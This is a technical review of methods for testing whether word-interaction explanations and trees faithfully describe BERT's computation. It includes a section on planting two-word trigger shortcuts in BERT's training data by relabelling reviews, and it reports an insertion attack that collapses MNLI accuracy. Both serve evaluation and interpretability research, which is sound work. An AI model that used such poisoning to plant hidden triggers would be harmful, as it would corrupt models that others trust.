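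HEDGE scores zero because it uses signed interactions. For (*a* or *b*) and (*c* or *d*), the correct first cut is between *b* and *c*. The interaction across that cut is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because the function needs a true input from each side. A cut after *a* gives 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, because *b*, *c* and *d* are enough without *a*. HEDGE makes the cut with the lowest value, so it separates *a* from *b*, and its next cut separates *d* from *c*. The tree therefore groups *b* with *c* and contains neither correct group. Redundant words in a film review, such as "dull" and "boring", have the same OR structure.

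The third method in the table also uses signed interactions but builds its tree from the bottom up, and its scores are identical to HEDGE's. The direction of building therefore makes no difference on these functions, although Chen and colleagues had argued for cutting from the top. Taking absolute values removes the zero score but recovers only 61% of the groups. The rest of Zhang and colleagues' lead must come from how they measure interactions between larger groups and divide them by the surrounding interactions.

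This is good evidence for the algorithm, but the functions lack most of what makes BERT difficult. Zero is an ordinary input to a Boolean function, so nobody has to choose a stand-in for a missing word. Each variable belongs to one group, and the structure is a tree by construction. The interacting variables also appear to be neighbours in every function, since each half contains 1,024 functions, which is exactly the number of ways to divide a row of 11 variables into groups of neighbours. If so, the adjacency rule never excluded a correct group. The test shows that the algorithm can recover a contiguous tree when *v* contains one, but not whether BERT's *v* contains one.

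### Small networks that have mastered a grammar

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested interaction methods on trained networks. They generated strings from a simple artificial grammar, corrupted some of them slightly, and trained small networks to tell the corrupted strings from the intact ones. They kept only networks with 100% accuracy on both the training and the test strings, reasoning that a network could not do this without learning the grammar's rules. Their published scores come from a one-layer LSTM with 20 units, and they observed similar results with Transformers.

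For each symbol, they rank its interactions with the other symbols from weakest to strongest and record where the correct partner falls, on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect method scores 1.0, and random interactions score about 0.5.

They used three languages. In the first, a string is correct if its first two symbols are identical, whatever follows. The second consists of properly nested round and square brackets, where each opening bracket should interact with the bracket that closes it. In the third, the second half of each string mirrors the first. These are the scores of the Shapley interaction index under different removal rules:

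| What replaces a removed symbol | Identical first symbols | Nested brackets | Mirrored strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.70 | 0.555 | 0.472 |
| Symbol from a random correct string | 1.00 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Symbols drawn together from the corpus, ignoring context | – | 0.923 | 1.000 |
| Symbols drawn to fit those that remain | – | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| A fixed substitute for each symbol | – | 1.000 | 0.933 |

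With zero vectors as replacements, the index scores close to chance on brackets and below chance on mirrored strings, even though the network has mastered both languages. Context-conditioned replacements raise the bracket score from 0.555 to 0.989 without any change to the network or the index. Switching to the Shapley-Taylor index makes much less difference. It scores 0.583 with zero vectors and 0.991 with context-conditioned replacements.

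The fixed substitute shows why the choice of replacement matters so much. For brackets, it swaps round for square and square for round. Swapping both outer brackets of "([])" gives "[[]]", which is still correct, while swapping only one of them breaks the string. If correct strings score 1 and broken ones 0, the interaction of the outer brackets is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Swapping the first two brackets, which don't match each other, gives "[(])", which is broken, so their interaction is only 1. This replacement turns the grammar into a difference that the network was trained to detect, which a zero vector may not do.

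But designing that substitute required knowing the grammar, and Jumelet and Zuidema say it is unclear how it would transfer to natural language. The context-conditioned rule is more general, but it draws replacements from strings of the same language, so some of the structure in the interactions could come from the sampler. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would show how much of it does.

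Archipelago never scored above 0.554 on brackets. This may be because it merges selected pairs that share a symbol, so one wrong link can put brackets from different pairs into the same group. The result is a reason to be more cautious about its groups than about the individual pair scores that revealed a link between "lousy" and a distant "un".

### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa fine-tuned on CoLA. They limited sentences to 14 words so that they could calculate the Shapley-based indices exactly. English has no agreed list of interactions, so they compared each method's results with a dependency parse, which links each word to the word it grammatically depends on. In "the old dog barked", "old" depends on "dog" and "dog" on "barked". A method scored well if it found strong interactions between each word and the word it depends on.

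| Method | Zero vector | Padding token | Words drawn separately | Words drawn together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |

The zero vector did badly on the artificial languages but is among the best removal rules here. With the Shapley interaction index it scores 0.746, which means that a word's grammatical partner ranks above about three quarters of the other words. Someone choosing a removal rule from the bracket results would have rejected it.

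Nobody knows how to carry a guarantee of faithfulness from a small, controlled task to a large language model, which Jumelet and Zuidema call the Attribution Generalisation problem. They offer two readings of their results. Success on artificial languages may not predict whether a method is faithful on English, or it may predict this and the scores are low because RoBERTa relies less on grammatical dependencies than one might expect. The experiment cannot separate the two, because a low score could come from either the method or the model. They also did not test the context-conditioned replacements that worked so well on brackets, leaving those for future work because they would require a second language model to supply the words.

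The scores above 0.5 are also weaker evidence of grammatical structure than they seem. Group ablation has the highest score in the table, but it only measures how far the output falls when two words are removed together. Verbs and nouns have many dependents and often matter to the prediction, so this measure could find many correct partners without detecting any interaction. A method that favours nearby words could do the same, because English words often depend on a neighbour. Jumelet and Zuidema report no baseline that ranks nearby words first. They found that agreement with the parse correlated only weakly with the model's acceptability score (rank correlation 0.14).

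### Why agreement with grammar measures plausibility

A sentence's parse is the same whichever network is being explained. Suppose one classifier uses grammar and another only counts words of praise. A faithful explanation of the second should not look like a parse, so it would score poorly if explanations were tested against grammar. A method that drew grammatical trees without running either classifier would score well. Agreement with a parse therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, even when the parse comes from an automatic parser instead of a person.

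Zhang and colleagues compared their trees with a parser's output on CoLA as well as on SST-2:

| Source of the tree | F1 on CoLA | F1 on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36.1 | 17.7 |
| ELMo | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| CNN | 15.2 | 11.7 |
| LSTM | 12.7 | 29.1 |
| Transformer | 3.5 | 23.5 |
| Random | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Right-branching | 60.5 | 47.4 |

The right-branching tree beats every network on both tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks' logic differs considerably from human knowledge. That may be true, but it follows only if the trees are faithful, because a method that failed to recover BERT's interactions could also produce trees that don't resemble parses.

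The differences between rows are more informative than the absolute scores. BERT's trees match grammar much better than random trees do on CoLA, where the task is to judge grammar, but hardly better on SST-2, where a few emotional words can decide the answer. Pure noise would not easily explain this contrast, but a bias towards certain tree shapes could, because the two tasks use different sentences and the bias might fit one set better than the other. Building trees from an untrained BERT on both sets would test that explanation.

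### Shortcuts planted in the training data

A better test uses BERT itself but gives it a rule that the researchers know. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this by adding artificial examples to the training data. They inserted special tokens into copies of real texts and changed the labels to follow a simple rule. The artificial examples enlarged each dataset by 20%. They planted three kinds of rule:

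- **Single token:** one token means "negative" and another means "positive".
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two tokens appear together, and the label depends on which comes first.

To check that BERT had learned each rule, they tested it on new texts that all contained the planted tokens. Accuracy was at least 99.7% for every combination of rule and dataset. A BERT trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in them indicated the answer. On ordinary texts, average accuracy fell by no more than 0.6 points for any dataset, so the planted rule had not displaced what BERT learned from real language.

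They then measured how many of the planted tokens each explanation method ranked at the top. On SST-2 the results for BERT included these:

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered sentences | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline, probability | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The last method finds a single token fairly well but does no better on ordered pairs than a random ranking, which scores about 0.10. Success on a one-word rule is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on rules that need two words. The settings also affect the results. Integrated gradients rose from 0.10 to 0.71 on ordered pairs when the baseline used mask tokens instead of padding and the method explained the model's output score instead of its probability.

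The length of the gradient works very well, but it doesn't show whether tokens interact. It gives each token a positive score, and the two planted tokens would rank first whether the model used them together or separately. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that scores of this kind don't show interactions, and they left methods designed for interactions out of their comparison.

*A Multi-Grained Self-Interpretable Symbolic-Neural Model For Single/Multi-Labeled Text Classification* (2023) adapted the protocol to a classifier that builds a tree as part of its computation. The planted shortcut was four adjacent tokens, and the classifier passed only if one span covered all four and carried the right label. This criterion suits trees better than a ranking of tokens does, but it cannot test the adjacency rule because the planted tokens were always adjacent.

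### Planted interactions in recent benchmarks

*XAI-Units* (2025) includes a unit test in which one feature changes the weight of another. The test's model follows a formula, so the true interaction is known, but the model has none of the complications of a pretrained Transformer.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) comes closer. It examines pretrained language models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters that return class probabilities in a single pass. Its instructions contain rules about code words such as "velvet" and "cobalt". For example, a routine medical note counts as an emergency if a given word appears. The 86 cases include 16 in which two words must both be present, 28 in which any one of two or three words is enough, and 18 with a decoy word that should have no effect.

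In the study, interactions calculated from log-odds recovered 89.3% to 100% of the OR rules, while those calculated from probabilities recovered 57.1% to 82.1%. If each of the 28 OR cases counts once, that is 25 to 28 correct against 16 to 23. The sample is small, but the results support calculating interactions from log-odds instead of probabilities. However, these models read the rule in their instructions, whereas a fine-tuned BERT would have to store it in its weights. Delaunay also tests lists of interactions, not trees.

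Nobody appears to have published a test of HEDGE or of Zhang and colleagues' trees on a BERT with a planted two-word rule. Bastings and colleagues' protocol provides most of what such a test would need.

### Planting a two-word rule in BERT

Take two invented tokens, "zib" and "dax", and add them to BERT's vocabulary. The rule is that a review containing both is positive, while either token alone changes nothing. The training data need three kinds of artificial review:

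1. Reviews with both tokens, all labelled positive. Many of them should originally have been negative.
2. Reviews with only "zib", which keep their original labels.
3. Reviews with only "dax", which also keep their original labels.

The second and third kinds must include enough negative reviews that neither token alone predicts the label. The tokens should sometimes be adjacent and sometimes several words apart. One then fine-tunes BERT on the original and artificial reviews together, and a second copy on the original reviews only.

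High accuracy on reviews with both tokens is necessary but doesn't prove that BERT uses both. A network that treats "zib" alone as positive would also get every one of those reviews right. The same gap affects the token-in-context rule of Bastings and colleagues. They added texts with only one of the tokens to discourage this simpler solution, but their accuracy test used only texts with the complete shortcut. One therefore has to run BERT on four versions of each test review. The scores below, the gap between "positive" and "negative", are invented:

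| What BERT learned, and the review | Neither token | "zib" only | "dax" only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two-word rule, negative review | −4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 8 |
| "zib" means positive, negative review | −4 | 4 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| The two-word rule, positive review | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The first two networks give the same answer when both tokens are present, but the tokens interact only in the first. The third row shows that even a network built to have an interaction has none if the review was already positive, so a method that finds no interaction there is correct. The test should use only reviews where the measured interaction is large.

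This check also has to use the removal rule of the method under test. If BERT applies the planted rule to normal text but its output changes erratically when a padding token replaces "zib", the interaction in *v* will differ from the planted one, and a method that reports it accurately would appear to fail. Comparing BERT's output when "zib" is deleted with its output when "zib" is replaced by the padding token reveals the problem before anyone scores the method.

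Invented tokens cannot show whether sampling, used as a removal rule, restores the word it was meant to remove. A masked language model that never saw "zib" will not restore it, but it may well restore "never" in "never fails". To test sampling, one should repeat the experiment with two ordinary words. Bastings and colleagues note that existing words can serve as shortcuts if the data contain no counterexamples.

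### Scoring a tree against the planted rule

For a list of interactions, we can rank all word pairs by strength and record the position of "zib" and "dax". In a tree, the root always contains both tokens, so the natural measure is the size of the smallest node that contains them. If the tokens are adjacent, a good tree should join them directly, but a random tree would do this fairly often, because 28% of the contiguous trees over 14 words join any given pair of neighbours. A method that joins them half the time has therefore found something, but much less than a 50% success rate suggests.

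If three words separate the tokens, the smallest node that can contain both has five words. Comparing results at different distances would directly measure how much the adjacency rule worsens them, on a network where a distant interaction certainly exists. Some test reviews should also pair "zib" with an unrelated invented token, to see whether the method reports an interaction between any two strange words.

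A rule that always holds is easy to detect because BERT can learn to respond to it very strongly. Labelling only 80% of the reviews that contain both tokens as positive weakens the rule. A well-calibrated network would then give those reviews a score gap of about ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Repeating the test with rules of several strengths shows how small an interaction the method can detect among the natural ones.

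Failure on such a test would be strong evidence against a method, because the planted interaction is simpler than most that BERT could learn from reviews. Success would be weaker evidence in its favour, since natural interactions overlap and vary with context, and the Attribution Generalisation problem still applies. But generalising from this test would be a smaller step than generalising from brackets to English, because the architecture, the sentences and the removal rule would be the same and only the fine-tuning data would differ.

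## Comparing the explanation with BERT's internal computation

A BERT that has learned a planted two-word rule must use both words, but the rule doesn't determine where in the network BERT combines them, or whether it combines either with other words first. Output scores can't determine this either, as two short procedures for "never really fails" show. Let *n*, *r* and *f* equal 1 when "never", "really" and "fails" are present and 0 otherwise.

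Procedure A first combines "really" and "fails" by computing *g* = *f*(5 + *r*). If *g* is 0, it outputs −*n*. Otherwise, it outputs −2 if "never" is absent and *g* − 3 if it is present. Procedure B first combines "never" and "fails" by computing *h* = −*n* − 2*f* + 5*nf*. It then outputs *h* + 1 if *h* is 2 and "really" is present, and *h* otherwise.

| Words kept | *g* in A | *h* in B | Output of both |
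|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| never | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| really | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fails | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| never, really | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| never, fails | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| really, fails | 6 | −2 | −2 |
| all three | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Zhang and colleagues' tree joins "really" and "fails" first, which matches the steps of A but not those of B. Distinguishing A from B requires changing *g* or *h* directly and observing the output.

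### Swapping internal states

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) do this with interchange interventions. They run a network on a source input and save one of its internal states. Then they run it on a base input, replace the state at the same location with the saved one, and let the network finish.

Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. If the network computes the sum of the first two at some location, then copying the state there from a run on the source input (4, 5, 6) into a run on the base input (1, 2, 3) should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If every pair of inputs gives the expected result, the location plays the role of the intermediate sum. A simple procedure whose intermediate values all pass this test is a causal abstraction of the network.

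The test distinguishes procedure A from procedure B. With the full sentence as the base and "really" alone as the source, if the network has a state for "really fails", copying it from the source into the base should give the output for "never really", which is −1. Copying *g* = 0 in procedure A gives −1, while copying *h* = 0 in procedure B gives 0.

A more common way to look inside a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some piece of information from a hidden state. Geiger and colleagues show why this is weaker evidence. They construct a network that adds numbers, in which one neuron holds the sum of the first two numbers but has no connection to the output. A probe recovers this sum perfectly, even though it has no effect on the network's output.

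### A tree that BERT partly follows

Geiger and colleagues applied the test to BERT on MQNLI, an artificial dataset of sentence pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. An algorithm labels each pair by working up a tree from matching words to noun phrases to larger phrases, deriving each relation from the ones below. BERT reached 88.5% accuracy on a test set designed to be hard, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM.

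For each node above the words, they looked for a hidden vector that holds the relation between the two matching phrases. They took 1,000 sentence pairs that the network classified correctly and swapped states between all of them, for a million swaps per location. They computed the expected answer for each swap by replacing the relation at that node in the labelling algorithm. They then searched for the largest set of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the expected answer.

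For almost every node, they found such a set in BERT that covered what they call a significant number of examples. The sets for the LSTM were much smaller. The relation between the object noun phrases was easiest to find in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the first sentence's adjective, whereas probes detected it at nearly every location tested.

This is the best evidence here that a BERT model can compute something like the nodes of a tree, but the training made that result more likely, because Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT on the matching phrases, labelled with the relations the tree assigns them. Without those examples, test accuracy fell to 54.5%. The larger version of SST-2 also contains labelled phrases, but its labels give each phrase's sentiment and don't specify how a network should combine the phrases.

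The size of the set can also make BERT seem to match the explanation better than it does. Many swaps should leave the label unchanged, and swaps at a location that BERT ignores all pass that test. Geiger and colleagues require only one pair in the set for which the label should change. They separately report success rates for swaps that should change the label, and these rates are more informative.

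They also tested one node at a time, so BERT could pass both tests by computing the relation between two noun phrases and the relation between two verb phrases separately, each directly from the words. To show nesting, one would have to swap the state of the smaller phrase and check that the state of the larger phrase changes accordingly.

An earlier study, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), found a similar partial match on a simpler task, where the answer depends on negation and the relation between two words. A vector in BERT's third layer behaved like a variable for that relation within four sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

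Accurate answers do not guarantee such a match. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) fine-tuned BERT on MQNLI with extra training data and found excellent task accuracy but very low accuracy under swaps. The swapped vectors all came from the position of the first sentence's verb, so BERT may have stored the relation elsewhere. When the researchers instead trained BERT to give the right answer after swaps, both accuracies became nearly perfect from layer 6 onward. A network can therefore learn to follow a given tree, but it can also answer correctly without storing the tree's intermediate results in the expected place.

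### Testing one node of an interaction tree

The same test would work on a node of an extracted tree, with BERT's own output on a recombined sentence as the target. An interaction tree can't supply the target because it only specifies which words belong together, whereas the labelling algorithm for MQNLI specifies the value at every node.

To test the node "really fails", take "It never really fails" as the base and "It always nearly works" as the source. Copy one hidden vector from the source run into the base run, then compare the result with BERT's normal scores for four sentences. These scores are invented:

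| Score after the swap | Sentence with that score | What the copied vector carries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | It never really fails | nothing that BERT uses here |
| −4 | It never nearly works | the phrase "really fails" |
| 5 | It always really works | "never" and "fails" together |
| −1 | It always nearly works | the whole sentence |

A score near −4 supports the tree and a score near 5 supports a different grouping. All three words must differ between the two sentences, because if both contained "really", the last two rows would describe the same sentence.

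The test should copy a single vector from after the first layer. Copying the input vectors of "nearly" and "works" together would always give −4, because that feeds BERT the recombined sentence. Although a tree describes one sentence, the test needs many sentence pairs with different words in the three places, and the words should have the same number of word pieces so that positions line up. Failure at every single vector would be evidence against the node but wouldn't refute it, because BERT might represent the phrase across several positions.

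### Two objections to swapping

Removing words produces inputs that were not in BERT's training data, and swapping states may similarly produce combinations of vectors that never occur naturally. By the fourth layer, the vectors at "It" and "never" also contain information about "fails", so replacing only the vector at "fails" gives the later layers conflicting information about the sentence. If the output stays the same, BERT may have used the information about "fails" in the other vectors. If it changes unexpectedly, the conflict may be the reason. A copied vector is still less unusual than a vector of zeros, because BERT produced it.

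A control can measure the damage by copying the vector from "It always really fails" into "It never really fails". If the vector represents only the phrase "really fails", the score should stay at 3. A large change means that either the vector also depends on "never" or the swap disturbs the network. Either way, the node fails the test.

The other objection is that the tester can choose what counts as a state. Procedure B has no state for "really fails", but a tester can invent one. After its first step, B holds *h* and *r*. Each combination of "never" and "fails" gives a different *h*, so *h* and *r* together determine which words are present. The tester can decode the words, make "really" and "fails" present or absent as they are in the source, and encode the result as a new *h* and *r*. With the full sentence as the base and "really" alone as the source, this gives *h* = −1 and *r* = 1,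 and B outputs −1, as the tree predicts. B passes the test for a step it doesn't perform, because the decoding and encoding supply the state that B lacks.

The same trick works on any network whose hidden state still identifies the input, so an interchange test is meaningful only if the alignment between states and nodes is simple. Geiger and colleagues copy whole vectors at fixed positions, which excludes this trick, but they also search many locations and report the best one. Using some sentences to choose the location and others to test it would correct for the search. Running the same search for a wrong tree would show how often a node passes by chance.

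### Searching for the tree that fits best

In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) search for the tree that best describes a network's hidden vectors, rather than testing a given tree. In a strictly bottom-up computation, the vector for "red apples" would be the same in every sentence, because nothing outside the phrase could affect it. They therefore compute each span's vector twice, once in the full sentence and once with the span's words blocked from attending to the rest of the sentence. The distance between the two vectors measures how much the span's vector depends on context.

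The tree projection is the binary tree whose spans have the smallest total distance. To measure how tree-like a network is, Murty and colleagues compare this total with that of random trees:

tree score = average total for random trees − total for the best tree.

The comparison is necessary because a network that ignored context altogether would have small distances for every tree.

Murty and colleagues prove that the total for the best tree is an upper limit on the error of the best tree-structured network. The proof uses a network that outputs, for every span in the data, the vector the span has in isolation. Such a network may need to be large enough to memorise all the spans, so a small total means that some tree-structured network fits well, though a compact one may not. They also state that their account is functional, meaning that it doesn't require the attention patterns to look like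 a tree.

Their experiments used encoders with two, four or six layers, trained from scratch on three tasks that turn sentences or nested commands into formal outputs. The encoder became more tree-like during training in seven of eight cases. On two of the three tasks, the best tree moved closer to the correct grammatical one. Part of that agreement comes from tuning, because they chose the layer at which to start blocking attention based on how well the resulting trees matched the grammar.

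The trees were tested by adding noise to one word's input vector and measuring how far another word's final vector moved. In six of the eight encoders, the noise had a larger effect when the two words were in the same group of the tree than when they were equally far apart but in different groups. Random trees showed little difference. On the two tasks examined, the tree score also predicted accuracy on new combinations of words better than ordinary validation accuracy did.

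Murty and colleagues got much weaker results when they trained encoders to predict masked words, as in BERT's pre-training. Only two or three of five encoders became more tree-like (the figure caption and the text give different counts), and none moved closer to the grammar. They attribute this to the small amount of data. BERT was trained on far more data and has more layers, so these experiments don't settle whether it computes in a tree-like way.

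The measurement could be applied directly to an interaction tree by adding up the distances for its spans in the fine-tuned BERT and comparing the total with that of random trees. For "never really fails", this would test whether the vectors of "really fails" depend less on "never" than those of "never really" depend on "fails". Even a good result would not show that the tree describes how BERT classifies the sentence, because BERT classifies from the vector of the classification token, which may not depend on the word vectors in the way the tree suggests.

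### Trees built from attention

Some explanations start from the internals, so they don't need to be compared with them afterwards. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, score the attention connections in BERT. Each layer has 12 attention heads, each with its own matrix *A* of weights that determine how much every token takes from every other. They raise all the weights in a layer from zero to their actual values in 20 steps and average the slope of the output *F* along the way:

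score of a connection = its weight × average of ∂*F*/∂(weight).

A large attention weight can have a low score. For example, the token that marks the end of a sentence receives a lot of attention, but its connections contribute little to the prediction.

To build a tree, they keep the connections that score above 40% of the highest score in their layer and link the tokens from the top layer down, ending at the classification token. The linked words need not be neighbours. In a positive review that begins "seldom has a movie so closely", the tree links the opening words to "has" and a later phrase to "spirit", and both lead to the verb "matched".

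These links don't measure interactions in the sense of *v(S)*, because two words can both have high-scoring connections without changing each other's effect.

In Hao and colleagues' main ablation, disabling the two highest-scoring attention heads in every layer made accuracy fall sharply, while keeping only those two gave nearly 97%. The second figure is suspiciously high because the complete model doesn't exceed 93% on any class in their four datasets. They scored the heads with respect to the correct label, so the choice of heads probably revealed information about that label.

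A cleaner test ranked the heads on 200 separate examples. With only 10% of heads left, accuracy on MNLI was about 60% using this ranking and about 40% using one based on the gradient of the model's loss. This supports the head scores, but removing a head cuts all its connections, including many outside the tree. A test of the tree itself would set its individual connections to zero and compare the effect with that of removing other connections of equal weight in the same layer.

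Hao and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict BERT's behaviour by inserting the highest-scoring word patterns from some sentences into others. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence of MNLI pairs cut accuracy on the entailment class from 82.9% to 0.8%. The effect depended on the order and position of the inserted words, so it is unlikely to come from the words separately. This attack shows that the method can find influential patterns, but not that the rest of the tree is right.

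### Splitting every vector in two

Contextual decomposition follows a chosen phrase through the network by splitting each vector into a part β that comes from the phrase and a remainder γ. Chen and colleagues could not run the tree-building method on BERT because it relies on this technique, which had no rules for Transformer layers. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) supply those rules in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*.

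In a linear layer, the weights *W* act separately on the phrase's part, β, and the remainder, γ, and the constant *b* is split in proportion to the sizes of *W*β and *W*γ. If *W*β = 3, *W*γ = 1 and *b* = 2, the phrase gets 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and the remainder gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. In the attention layer, β contains only what the phrase's own parts produce together, and γ contains everything else. A product of "never" and "fails" is therefore part of γ when either word is scored alone, and part of β when both are scored as a phrase. Subtracting the two word scores from the phrase score would reveal the interaction.

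As with Shapley values, the parts add up to the correct total by definition. A different rule for splitting *b* would give the same total but a different phrase score, so the method also needs ablation tests.

Hsu and colleagues tested it on a different problem, finding the attention heads that a model needs for a task. They used GPT-2 Small, a text-generating model, and a four-layer model without feed-forward parts. Their rules also apply to BERT, but they report no results for it and build no trees over words. They replaced the heads outside the selected set with average activations and computed

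faithfulness = (score with selected heads − score with no heads) / (full score − score with no heads).

The selected heads did better than 80% of random sets, even when the random sets contained around 60% of the model. Average activations usually worked better than zeros as replacement values, so the choice of replacement matters inside a network as well as in its input.

A result from Hsu and colleagues shows that a high faithfulness value can mislead. On a task of completing Python documentation, the full model scored 3.661, the selected heads 3.235, and the model without heads −2.095, which gives a faithfulness of 0.93. Hsu and colleagues kept only test examples that the full model answered correctly, but the selected heads answered only 57% of them correctly.

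### Attributions of internal features

A recent approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features are easier to name than the vector itself. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attributions identify the features that influence a model. They used GPT-2 Small on SST-2, with a dictionary of 32,768 features for the model's seventh layer. The study did not include BERT, interactions or trees over words.

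They trained small classifiers to predict sentiment from the features and scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method. Then they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how likely it was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word. Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. The signs of the scores did not predict the direction of the effects. After correction for multiple testing, 6 of 15 associations remained significant, but three of those are the same result counted three times, because the three methods are equivalent for a linear classifier.

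For the nonlinear classifier, the attribution methods agreed with each other much better, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. Two tree-building methods could likewise agree because they share assumptions, such as the removal rule or adjacency. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that BERT computes what their trees show.

The comparison is unnecessarily strict because it can count correct attributions as errors. The scores explain the added classifiers, whereas the interventions measure GPT-2's choice between two words. A feature can predict a review's sentiment without affecting that choice.

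Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. If so, BERT could still be using the word "never" even if we can't find a single feature that responds when it is deleted.

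### What attention rules out

BERT's architecture might favour interactions. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove that a one-layer Transformer without position information cannot simply add up a weight for each word, except in trivial cases. The proof uses text that repeats one word. Because attention weights sum to 1, the attention layer averages identical vectors, so its output is the same for "good" and "good good". An additive model would count the weight of "good" twice in the second text. Leemann and colleagues report that experiments confirm the mismatch in common language models, which do use position information.

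The theorem covers texts of different lengths, whereas *v(S)* is defined on versions of one sentence. If a mask token replaces each missing word, every version has the same length *n*. A layer that attends equally to all positions and treats the mask token as a zero vector then outputs 1/*n* times the sum of the remaining words' vectors, which is additive in those words.

BERT adds a classification token to every input, so no input consists of one repeated word, which leaves another gap in the proof. Suppose this token contributes the vector (1, 0) and each word contributes (0, *w*), where *w* is its weight. With *k* words and equal attention, the average is (1/(*k* + 1), Σ*w*/(*k* + 1)). Dividing the second number by the first gives Σ*w*, and a large enough feed-forward part can do this division for texts up to a fixed length. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an additive BERT. Whether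 BERT is additive on a given sentence has to be measured, and the word weights fitted to DistilBERT left a good deal of the variance unexplained.

A model's score can be non-additive even when the model doesn't combine words into phrases. Suppose a model averages the values of the words present, and two words of value 4 appear beside a neutral word of value 0. The score is 0 with neither of the two words, 2 with one and 2.67 with both, which gives an interaction of 2.67 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −1.33. The interaction arises because each word reduces the other's weight in the average, not because the two form a phrase.

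Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate of this averaging kind, called SLALOM. It gives each word a value *u* and an importance *s*, and predicts

*v̂(S)* = Σ e^(*sᵢ*) *uᵢ* / Σ e^(*sᵢ*), summed over the words *i* in *S*.

The surrogate reportedly either predicts outputs substantially better than other surrogates or matches them with a fraction of the computation. It uses 28 numbers for a 14-word sentence, as many as a fitted tree, so it would be a natural comparison in a held-out ablation test.

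However, SLALOM cannot represent negation, because its score is a weighted average of the words' scores and so always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If "never" alone scores −1 and "fails" alone scores −2, SLALOM must give the two together a score between −2 and −1, while the model in the running example gives 2. A single attention average has the same limit, but BERT can overcome it with its feed-forward parts and further layers. If an interaction tree predicted held-out masks of a sentence better than SLALOM, that would be evidence that the words do more than reduce one another's weight in an average.
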